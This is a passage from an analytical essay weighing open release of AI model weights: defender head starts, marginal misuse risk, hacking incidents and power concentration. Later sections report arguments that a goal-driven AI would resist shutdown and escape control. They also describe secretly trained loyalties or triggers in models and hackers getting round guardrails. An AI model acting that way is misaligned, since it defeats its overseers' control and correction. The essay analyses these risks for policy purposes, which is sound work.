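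Grover could also help detect fake articles, which supports the team's argument. However, when the team discarded the articles that their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. Anyone with both the generator and the detector could use this method to produce fake news that gets past the detector. Shevlane and Dafoe were also sceptical of simply warning people not to trust what they read, since this burdens readers and may lead them to distrust true reports.

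Defences that exist because somebody published a model's weights are hard to find. Bengio and colleagues list many ways a society could prepare for harm from AI, including backups, media education and early detection of outbreaks, but find little concrete evidence of how well they work in this context. Funding is also small compared with spending on AI itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has awarded grants worth up to £4 million in total.

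Announcing a model can alert defenders even if access to it is restricted. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that within days of the Mythos announcement, the chair of the US Federal Reserve had warned the heads of the largest American banks about the model. The governor of the Bank of England said it might "crack the whole cyber risk world open." Most organisations couldn't use Mythos, but they could act on the warning. Open release would also have let them test their own systems with it, but attackers could have tested those systems too.

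### Early access for selected defenders

Anthropic instead set up Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos to companies and open-source organisations for defensive work. The twelve launch partners included Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, whose software runs on a large share of the world's computers. IBM joined in May, and Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access in June. OpenAI's Daybreak programme is also meant to give defenders more than the public gets. Mosk notes that both companies offer less restricted versions of their public models only to vetted security professionals.

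Mosk studied the effect of Glasswing by comparing its launch partners and IBM with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic doesn't allow to use its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, so in this case the extra discoveries didn't overwhelm the people writing patches.

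Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, had no access to Mythos and had to compete with it. Those who had previously worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. The programme indirectly helped some companies outside it, because skilled researchers moved to code that Mythos had not searched.

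The effect on attacks is harder to judge. Before Glasswing, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of disclosure, and this fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change. If attackers exploit 14 out of 1,000 disclosed flaws, and defenders then disclose 2,500, the same 14 make up less than 0.6% of the total. Much of the fall could therefore come from the rise in disclosures. Mosk thinks Mythos uncovered flaws that attackers hadn't yet found, which would prevent attacks later. The study gives some reassurance that disclosing so many more flaws didn't lead to more attacks. But it can't show whether users were safer, because Mosk could see when companies released patches but not when people installed them.

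Glasswing also left out many defenders. Huawei and Lenovo sell products around the world, but they had to rely on weaker models because of where they are based. Smaller organisations elsewhere had to wait for Anthropic to choose them. An open-weight model of the same strength would have been available to all of these defenders and their attackers at once.

### How long does the head start last?

Selected defenders keep their advantage only until attackers have a comparable model, which may happen when somebody publishes one. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months overall. Hedlin reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks. In February, Bengio and colleagues had put the overall lag at about a year, using data from 2025.

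A lag in months is an average, so it can hide large differences on particular tasks. ExploitBench, a US government test, measures how well a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Mosk reports a score of 57.2 for Mythos and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released two months after Glasswing began. The difference suggests that defenders with Mythos had a real head start, though how useful it is depends on how quickly they can use it.

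Suppose defenders get a new capability 120 days before attackers and begin patching the flaws it reveals, so that the share of systems still unpatched after *t* days is e^(−*t*/60). That share halves about every 42 days. If all defenders have early access, e^(−2), or about 14%, of systems are still exposed when attackers get the capability. If only half have early access, the other half haven't started patching, and the exposed share is 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 1, or about 57%. If the developer publishes the model on the first day, attackers and defenders start at the same time, when every system is exposed.

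We can also calculate how long the average system stays exposed after attackers get the capability, assuming the excluded defenders get it the same day.

| Who has early access | Exposed when attackers get the capability | Average time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| All defenders | 14% | 8 days |
| Half of defenders | 57% | 34 days |
| Nobody | 100% | 60 days |

In this example, giving half of the defenders early access is better than immediate open release. That half is much safer, and the other half is no worse off, since it has 60 days of exposure either way. But even if attackers had to wait ten years, half of all systems would still be exposed when attackers got access, so giving more defenders early access can matter more than delaying attackers.

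The result also depends on how quickly systems are patched. If the time constant were 180 days instead of 60, as it might be for hospital equipment that staff can rarely switch off, about 51% of systems would still be exposed after 120 days, even with early access for everyone. If no fix exists, as with some biological threats, the figure stays at 100% however long the head start is.

The model leaves out a lot. Programmers keep writing new flaws, attackers can study a patch to learn what it repairs, and excluded defenders may make some progress with weaker open-weight models while they wait. The result also depends on the assumption that excluded defenders eventually get the capability. If attackers steal a restricted AI model or build their own, and nobody publishes an equivalent, those defenders may remain exposed indefinitely, and open release would then help them. The model also treats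 every defender as separate, but a single patch from Microsoft can protect millions of customers who never had access to Mythos. Giving access to a few well-chosen companies might therefore protect far more than half of all systems, though it would not protect a hospital running old software that its maker no longer supports.

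## How much does open release add to misuse?

A criminal who breaks into a hospital's outdated computers with a downloaded model might have managed it without one, using older hacking tools or a hosted chatbot. Open release made a difference only if the attack would otherwise have failed, done less damage or never happened. That difference is called the marginal risk of the release. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the same criminal would have done without the model.

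### Working out the marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing how much open release adds to misuse. Several of these researchers worked at organisations that publish open models, including Meta and EleutherAI, but a sceptic of open release could use the same steps. The table applies the steps to attackers who use AI to search for software flaws, and gives the researchers' answers from early 2024.

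| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Searching for software flaws, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do the harm, how, and with what resources | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit |
| Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models | Attackers have long had automated search tools, and need only one flaw that works |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Defenders use the same tools, reward outsiders who report flaws, and protect systems in layers |
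| Added risk | Whether open models make things worse | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with an open model |
| Ease of new defence | How readily defenders can respond | Fairly easy, since defenders can use AI too and know their own systems better |
| Assumptions | What has to remain true | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low, partly because a closed model might not be much better protected. Security engineers routinely search code for flaws, as attackers do, so a company monitoring its service would struggle to tell an attacker's request from a defender's. A developer who publishes the weights gives up this monitoring, but loses little protection if the monitoring can't detect misuse.

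The assumptions in the last row are the weakest part of the assessment. Zhang cites an early expert poll suggesting that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. Restricted access to Mythos gave some defenders the best tools while others had to wait, so the same assumption may hold for Microsoft but not for the hospital.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies of misuse with their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. A study that shows a model describing a dangerous pathogen, for example, also has to check whether the same facts are already on the internet. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed. It leaves the marginal risk unknown rather than showing that it is small.

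The framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't compare the benefits of release with the risk or include what people lose when a developer withholds a model. It also can't cover threats that nobody has thought of.

### Choosing a baseline

An analyst also has to choose which models to compare a new one with. Zhang reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and that leading open models did about as well. Gpt-oss therefore added little compared with those open models.

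The comparison with o3 understates the risk of open release, because OpenAI's hosted safeguards still applied to o3 and a downloadable model of the same ability lacks them. How much it understates the risk depends on how well those safeguards worked, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe.

How much open release adds to misuse also depends on the attacker. A model might save a graduate student months of work even if a state laboratory would learn nothing from it. Zhang finds that developers often don't state their assumptions about attackers. He proposes that they specify an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they run any tests.

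A long series of releases can be dangerous even if each one adds little risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. Suppose the risk of a serious AI-assisted attack is 2% a year, and each of ten releases adds 0.2 percentage points. The first raises the risk from 2% to 2.2%, which its developer can fairly call minor. The tenth raises it from 3.8% to 4%, an even smaller relative increase. Together, the ten releases double the yearly risk. Sustained for a decade, that increase raises the chance of at least one attack from about 18% to about 34%.

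The 2025 report's remedy is to set a tolerable level of risk first and compare each release with it. If the limit in this example were 3%, the first five releases would be acceptable and the sixth would not, although it adds no more risk than the others. Bengio and colleagues repeated the warning about accumulating risk in the 2026 edition. The remedy seems right in principle, but nobody can measure the yearly risk of a rare attack to a fifth of a percentage point, and the sixth developer would probably dispute the estimate.

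If two competing companies are about to publish equally capable models, each can argue that its own release adds nothing to misuse because the other model will be available anyway. Both then publish, and attackers gain an ability that neither company accepts responsibility for.

### A laboratory trial in biology

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone on five tasks modelled on producing a virus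 from its genetic sequence, and assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed all three tasks in the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person doesn't show that chatbots helped or hindered people.

Other results slightly favoured the chatbots. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with a chatbot succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The chatbot group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the chatbots could have reduced the chance of success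 or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group to complete the core sequence. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Some participants may also have used the chatbots poorly. Forty per cent of the chatbot group never uploaded an image. The models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not recognise such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

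Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since models and people's skill in using them continue to improve. The trial tested only closed models, so it did not measure the effect of open release. But open-weight models trail closed ones by months, and by late 2026 people could probably download models at least as good as those in the trial. The result is therefore a rough guide to how much downloaded models can already help, but not to what the newest models can do. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. That is a reason not to rely on a trial of older models, though it isn't evidence that Opus 4.6 can provide such help.

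The trial also made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous process. Even the nine people who completed the core sequence did not show that they could carry out such a project alone.

### Attacks with open and closed models

Investigators have evidence of AI use in real hacking attacks. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported in August that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine work and develop malware. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, which carries the same story, attributes the finding to TeamT5, a Taiwanese research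 firm that obtained some of the hackers' scripts and logs. One group used DeepSeek to write code that exploits flaws, and another used it to map a company's internet domains. TeamT5 could not always identify which model the hackers had used.

Hackers used closed models too. A group that had broken into a Taiwanese technology company used Anthropic's Claude Code to move around inside the company's systems. A firm that sells hacking software consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank.

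TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said that hackers want Western models but have to work much harder to get round their guardrails, while DeepSeek is "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". This suggests that safeguards on closed models discourage some attackers, which supports the view that open release adds to misuse. But DeepSeek also offers a hosted service, so finding its name in an attacker's logs doesn't prove that the attacker downloaded the weights. If the attacker used the hosted service, a closed model with equally weak guardrails would have been just as useful.

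Cost also seems to limit misuse. TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model that it believed was too expensive for hackers to run. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* likewise predicts that misuse of the largest open models will come mainly from well-resourced groups. This protection will weaken if smaller models become as capable.

Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes one attacker in more detail, whose AI agent relied mainly on DeepSeek. Once instructed, the agent chose targets, downloaded published attack code and launched attacks without further help. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. In one session, it found 84 servers running a program with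 a serious flaw, judged that only one might be vulnerable, and failed to break in.

None of the agent's autonomous attacks succeeded. The attacker also targeted more than 460 systems by hand, and three of those attacks worked. Unit 42 nevertheless called the agent's workflow a "functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability", and it clearly saved the attacker a lot of work. It also makes the 2024 assessment of added risk look dated, although this agent exploited already published flaws rather than discovering new ones.

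### Sexual images of children and non-consenting adults

By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for sexual images of people who have not consented. Such images existed long before current AI models, and one earlier automated service produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But people can adapt open models to depict a particular person, and once someone shares an adapted model, others can use it with little skill. Users can easily get round the guardrails on open image models, whereas developers of closed ones can enforce them. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real incidents that clearly harmed victims.

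Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. They cite the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material from the internet, and other research. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the volume of synthetic material may overwhelm the police.

Abusive images made with open models are the clearest evidence that open release has increased misuse. Such an image is harmful as soon as it exists, whereas a model's advice about biology does no harm until somebody succeeds in the laboratory. But Bengio and colleagues point out that there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

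Websites can take down the images and the models adapted to make them, and lawmakers can punish the people who distribute them, but images can still circulate on small, anonymous or encrypted platforms. Kapoor and colleagues also expect people to keep misusing the models that are already public, even if future ones have good safeguards. Earlier releases have already done so much damage that a new image model with the same weaknesses might seem to add little risk.

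### What nobody can see

Researchers can show that a kind of misuse is possible, as OpenAI did when it trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. Investigators can document the cases they find, but neither method measures total misuse. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers don't see requests by default when people run open models on their own machines, on rented computers or through hosting companies. A specialised host knows which models it is running and could work with the developer to look for abuse, but nobody can do this on a private machine.

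Developers can add hidden marks to AI-generated text and images to show their origin, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that people who run an open model themselves can leave out or remove these marks.

Investigators found some of the hacking cases by luck. Unit 42 discovered its attacker because the AI agent had misconfigured a file server and exposed the whole operation. Researchers learned about the ChatGPT case from screenshots on a public shared drive. OpenAI could have had its own record of that use, but it would have had none if the hackers had run a downloaded model.

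Comparing the number of known misuse cases for open and closed models is misleading. Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 operations with closed models and 1,000 with open ones. If companies detect 30% of the closed-model operations and outsiders discover 2% of the open-model ones, the public record will show 300 cases against 20. Closed models will look 15 times as dangerous even though attackers used both equally.

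This problem is worse for some harms than for others. People would notice a large epidemic even if nobody could establish whether AI had helped cause it. The absence of an epidemic traced to AI is therefore weak evidence that AI has not yet made one easy to cause. We can't reason this way about fraud, because someone who receives a convincing fake email from a bank usually can't tell whether an open model, a closed model or a person wrote it.

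### If people don't use the controls

Kapoor and colleagues cover only intentional misuse and leave out AI takeover. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models, co-wrote the framework, but this is a reasonable description of the evidence. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of an unreleased model. However, we shouldn't expect much evidence until open models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

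Byrnes thinks such a catastrophe is likely even if control is technically easy, because not everyone will use the available methods. He expects somebody to build an AI that is strongly driven to achieve a particular result and will invent new tools or find unconventional ways to achieve it. He expects some people to do this because they want better solar cells, a military victory or a famous research paper, and think an AI that shares their ambition is the best way to get it. Others will think it unethical to make AI with no aspirations of its own, or will trust a guardrail that doesn't work. A few will want AI to replace humanity, or will be curious to see what happens.

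Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable AI to escape human control permanently if it prioritizes its goal over obedience. Staying in operation and acquiring resources would help it achieve almost any goal, so it would have reason to resist shutdown.

Most of these people would not intend harm, so measures aimed at criminals would do little to stop them. A company could make the same mistake with a private model, but publishing a capable model gives more people the chance to do so. If control is as easy as Belrose and Pope believe, anyone with the weights could also replace the model's obedience with a goal of their choosing.

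An optimist can reply that careful owners will probably have most of the powerful AI systems and can use them to contain the rest. The careful owners' systems could fix the software flaws that an escaped AI would exploit, look for signs of its activity, and help people disconnect the computers it was using. Companies also have a commercial reason to be careful, since customers won't want an AI that ignores instructions.

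This reply requires containment to work almost every time. Suppose controlled systems stop 99 out of 100 dangerous ones before they do irreversible harm. If people create ten dangerous systems a year, the chance that at least one gets through that year is about 10%. If they create 100, it is about 63%. The calculation treats each case as independent. Defenders could do better if they learned from every attempt, or worse if all their defences shared a weakness. Either way, containment has to become more reliable as more people become able to build such systems.

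The controlled systems also have to stay ahead. Nesov, commenting on Byrnes's post, thinks the only plausible way to keep up may be to have the first aligned AI systems solve the remaining problems. But he worries that commercial pressure to deploy AI will create new problems faster than those systems can solve them. Open release could make this harder by giving careless people models not far behind the best ones. It could also give more defenders capable systems, which would help if defence is easier than attack.

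Byrnes acknowledges that reasonable people can disagree about whether containment would work, but he doesn't think anyone who considers the question carefully could put the chance of a catastrophic takeover as low as 1%. Belrose and Pope's figure could still be right if uncontrolled systems remain weak or defenders become very strong. But their arguments about training don't establish either condition, because they concern what developers can achieve when they try to control an AI.

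Containment may also require careful owners to monitor other people's computers and switch some off. Anyone with AI that could do this reliably, and permission to use it, would have a lot of power over everyone else.

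## Does restricting AI models concentrate power, and does releasing them spread it?

Pope warned in 2023 that he expected AI to concentrate power, for two reasons. Developers get more capable models by spending more on size, data and running time, so having a lot of money is one of the best ways to build a very powerful AI. And because AI is easier to control than people, it will loyally serve whoever pays for it. An owner whose AI could monitor other people's computers and switch them off would have the kind of power he warned about.

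For now, a billionaire's brain works about as well as anyone else's, and getting more done means hiring people, who can object, leak documents or resign. Pope says our society relies on this "universal basic intelligence", and he expects it to end once governments, companies and the rich can buy intelligence directly. He thinks societies probably don't recover from centralisation beyond a certain level.

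Pope thinks a government that used AI to read its citizens' messages could also monitor much of what they say aloud, since most people carry smartphones. If 50 million people each produced 20,000 tokens of speech and text a day, an AI could read the resulting trillion tokens for $100,000 a day, or about $37 million a year, at an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens. The East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff for a population of roughly 16 million. Collecting everybody's words would still be difficult, and Pope thinks this is the main obstacle.

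In freer countries, Pope fears manipulation tailored to one person. An attacker would train a model to imitate how the target's beliefs change, search for a sequence of messages or events that changes the model's beliefs as intended, and then try it on the target. In 2023, Pope doubted that any existing language model imitated people well enough, but thought somebody could build one that did without exceeding GPT-4's abilities.

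Pope also sees forces working against centralisation. Running a model costs far less than training it, so once an AI has learned a skill, its owner can offer that skill to many people cheaply. This makes employing a large staff of rare experts less of an advantage, an effect he takes very seriously. He is less hopeful about small specialised models replacing large ones, because he expects them to have the same mixed effects as ordinary software.

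### When a ruler no longer needs people

In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described in more detail how a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs many soldiers to follow orders and many officials to keep the ministries running, so it can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that can do their jobs removes this check.

Suppose a president needs 20 commanders to carry out an illegal order, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If AI that always obeys replaces 15 of the commanders, the chance rises to 0.9^5, or about 59%. Real refusals aren't independent, because commanders watch what their colleagues do, but replacing any commander with obedient AI still leaves fewer people who might refuse.

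Easy control makes this danger worse, since a would-be dictator couldn't rely on AI commanders if training often failed. In an online discussion of the coup argument, one commenter thought that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and would have few people left to check it. Someone also said that a successful coup would at least be evidence for alignment, since the AI would have handed power back to the person who asked for it.

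Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about several routes to a coup. The head of a government or company could openly deploy AI that is loyal to them personally. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a loyalty into a model that the army or civil service later adopts. A few people could also have exclusive use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as strategy or hacking.

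Publishing weights helps most against exclusive access, because rivals can download a comparable model. It may help a little against secret loyalties, since outsiders can examine the weights, although ordinary tests can miss a hidden trigger. It could worsen the problem of AI that is openly loyal to one leader. A developer can train a hosted model to refuse illegal orders, and AI commanders running on the same weights would probably all refuse, but a president who has the weights can fine-tune that refusal away.

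### Prices and access

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says the benefits of open weights include market competition and more influence for people outside a few powerful countries and laboratories. Any company with suitable chips can host an open-weight model, so a customer who dislikes one host's prices or rules can use the same model through another host.

This seems to keep prices down. A Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn survey, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), gives results from DeepSWE, a software engineering test in which every model used the same agent software. The Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the best model. GLM-5.3 averaged $3.99 per task and Claude Fable 5 averaged $13.41.

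Open weights also make it harder for anyone to cut off access. Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* mentions a brief ban on overseas access to Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. Such a ban can cut a foreign company off from a hosted model overnight, but it can't remove a model the company has already downloaded. Hugging Face (2026) similarly argues that states can adapt open models to local data under their own laws and run them on domestic hardware.

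Businesses seem to value this independence. In *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, 龙 reports that open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, a platform for building web applications. The article quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that technology companies don't want to hand their core abilities to a service they can't control. His company hosts open models, so he has an interest in saying this, but customers may well agree because of what closed developers charge.

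### Chips, data and the best models

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in 2024 that openness alone doesn't spread power, because a few companies still own most of the computing power and data and have the easiest access to users. Running a large open model, for example, requires expensive computing power.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Global Times' *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*. At half a byte per weight, they take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least ten chips. Renting ten chips continuously at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $260,000 a year. A newspaper might be able to afford one copy, while a government could run 10,000 copies of the same model, enough to read everybody's messages.

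Training a comparable model from scratch takes far more chips, and most of them come from Nvidia. In Hugging Face's autumn survey, 41.6% of the leading models used Nvidia hardware for training. About half of the leading models don't disclose their training hardware, so Nvidia's share is roughly four fifths of those that do.

The strongest models also remain closed. The survey finds that leading open models match closed ones after two to five months, but the gap can be much larger on difficult work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, while most of the open models tested scored below 10%. A lag of a few months limits how long a closed developer can charge monopoly prices, but it gives less protection against a coup, which could be over in weeks.

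Even people who can afford to run an open model inherit many of its developer's choices. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points out that when developers withhold the data and code, their decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the weights. A company using the model can fine-tune it to remove a refusal it has noticed, but it may never learn which languages or subjects the developer left out of training.

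### Who publishes the models people download

At the end of 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for up to 60% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to The Decoder. Chinese developers overtook American ones in 2025. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open language models. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American ones 723 million and European ones 163 million.

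More than a dozen Chinese organisations publish strong models, according to a Stanford analysis described in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports that in almost every month of 2026 covered by Hugging Face's summer report, the largest open model from a Chinese laboratory was bigger than the largest from an American one. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, attributes part of China's success to a feedback loop in which low prices attract users and wide use helps developers improve their models, which attracts more users.

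Chinese models have also become common in research and in other countries' products. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models? (2026)* examines which models scientists choose for their papers. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), also from Global Times, cites a South Korean think tank's count of 1,845 models published by the country's developers.

| What the researchers counted | Chinese share | Source |
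|---|---|---|
| Downloads of all kinds of model from Hugging Face, over about a year to March 2026 | 41% | Hugging Face |
| Downloads of the main open language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | Lambert and Brand |
| New models adapted from the main open ones, February 2026 | 70% | Lambert and Brand |
| Text processed by leading open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted AI, January 2026 | 73% | Lambert and Brand |
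| Open-weight models in papers that use a single model family, 2026 | 60.5% | *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* |
| Base models of new South Korean models, January to August 2026 | 49.3% | Ma |

Download counts are only a rough measure of how much a model is used. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves millions of customers with it adds one. Counts also differ in what they include. Business Standard reports more than 3 billion downloads of Alibaba's models in six months, whereas Lambert and Brand found 942 million for its Qwen family in more than two years. But the other measures in the table also show a large Chinese share.

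A few developers account for most of these downloads. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of each supplier's share. Dividing 1 by that total gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. Qwen had about 46% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, and Meta's Llama had about 23%. Their squared shares add up to 0.267, so the market is at least as concentrated as one with 3.7 equal suppliers, however many small developers share the rest.

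Independent developers' share of all downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, according to Hugging Face. However, many of them compress or adapt models that large companies trained. These developers help decide which models ordinary people can run, but they depend on someone else to publish a good one.

Reliance on a few Chinese developers does spread some power. Alibaba can't take Qwen back from people who have downloaded it, and American companies and officials can no longer alone decide who gets a capable model. People can also switch between Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM more easily than if one company published them all.

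The ability to make the next model has spread much less. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model usually peaks soon after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so most users will want newer versions. Alibaba could stop publishing them, or the Chinese government could tell it to. South Korea has named five national champions to build domestic models, but only 14.9% of the new models in Ma's report started from a South Korean one. Because so many products rely on a few base models, a flaw or political bias in one of them could affect people in many countries.

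### When wide access invites central control

Spreading a dangerous technology could centralise power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued this in 2019 with a thought experiment about nuclear weapons. They require rare materials and large facilities, but Bostrom imagined that physicists had discovered a way for anyone to make one from glass, metal and a battery. Somebody would do it, even if most people never would. His vulnerable-world hypothesis is that continued invention will eventually produce something about this dangerous, and that civilisation will then very probably be devastated unless governments become far better at preventing crime and cooperating with each other.

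Small differences in access can matter a great deal in such a world. If a million people can build the weapon and one in 100,000 is willing to use it, we should expect ten attacks. If only 1,000 people can build it and they are no more willing to use it, the chance of an attack is about 1%. Bostrom considers watching everyone all the time as one way to prevent such attacks, but recognises that a tyrant could use the same system.

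Open release could lead to more surveillance, which weakens the argument that it protects people from tyranny. No government could recall a model's weights once people had downloaded them. If the model could guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus, voters might demand that officials monitor private computers and laboratories. Restricting the model beforehand would require officials to supervise only the few companies able to train it. Someone who fears a surveillance state therefore has a reason to keep the most dangerous models closed.

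The strength of this reason depends on what a model can do. The evidence that AI helps beginners with laboratory biology is still unclear, and governments don't need to watch everyone to deal with a model that makes fraud cheaper. A society can also tolerate more dangerous tools in private hands if it can patch its software or vaccinate its population quickly enough, whereas Bostrom's hypothetical bomb has no defence. And closing a model in one country helps only until a developer elsewhere publishes an equivalent, so lasting restriction would require an international agreement.

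### Would enforcing a pause lead to tyranny?

Belrose objects to the strongest form of such an agreement, a global pause on AI development. She thinks governments are very unlikely to achieve one, because every country would gain by refusing to join or cheating. If they did, she thinks the global institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

Better hardware would make enforcement more intrusive over time. Belrose cites a doubling of chip performance per dollar every two and a half years. At that rate, an illegal training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 6,000 similarly priced ones in ten years and 400 in twenty. Inspectors might start with a few large data centres and end up searching ordinary offices.

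Supporters of a pause can answer that governments should also restrict chips, which would keep the number of sites to inspect small, and that countries already inspect each other's nuclear facilities without a world government. Belrose expects hardware to be much harder to restrict because so many industries use it. The nuclear comparison also weakens as the equipment needed for AI gets smaller and cheaper, because inspectors have no rare material like enriched uranium to look for.

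Pope disagrees that a pause would necessarily centralise power. He thinks a pause that affected all the leading laboratories equally would very probably decentralise it, because others could catch up. A pause that affected only half of them would probably let the rest pull further ahead. He also tentatively guesses that slowing hardware progress would reduce centralisation, since large organisations benefit most from having more chips. But his argument is about the balance between companies and doesn't address Belrose's concern about the power of whoever enforces the pause. A pause could weaken the leading companies and still give its enforcer dangerous power.

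Whether an enforced pause is worthwhile depends largely on risks that nobody has measured. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 15%, believes a pause would remove all of it, and considers permanent tyranny just as bad. They should reject the pause if they think enforcing it would add a 30% risk of tyranny, but accept it if they think it would add only 5%. If a pause would also prevent some tyranny, for instance by making an AI-enabled coup less likely, they should subtract that reduction from the risk that enforcement adds.

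### Sharing control without publishing weights

Pope suspects that regulation will reduce centralisation on average, because countries behind in AI have less reason for strict safety rules and seem more optimistic about the technology. He makes an exception for China, which is ahead of most countries, optimistic about AI and already authoritarian. He most fears a regulator with wide discretion, such as a panel that must approve every new use of AI and can reject one because it dislikes the purpose. Political factions would compete to control such a panel, and the panel would have a reason never to accept that anyone had solved alignment. He would limit it to narrowly defined safety concerns and, as far as possible, objective measurements.

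He ends by proposing several policies to protect individual freedom. People should have a right to refuse simulation, which would prohibit the models of individuals that he expects manipulators to train. Governments should ban the use of AI for mass censorship at home and oppose it abroad. Regulation should include oversight and a right of appeal so that officials can't use it for political purposes, and a dedicated office should advise on how policies affect people's autonomy. None of these policies requires developers to publish their weights, and neither do the limits he wants on unequal access.

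Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also propose ways to share control of closed models. Developers can train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and give several institutions access to the most powerful abilities. A legislature or court with AI as good as the president's could more easily notice what the president was doing. Sharing control this way addresses the problem of exclusive access without also giving criminals the model.

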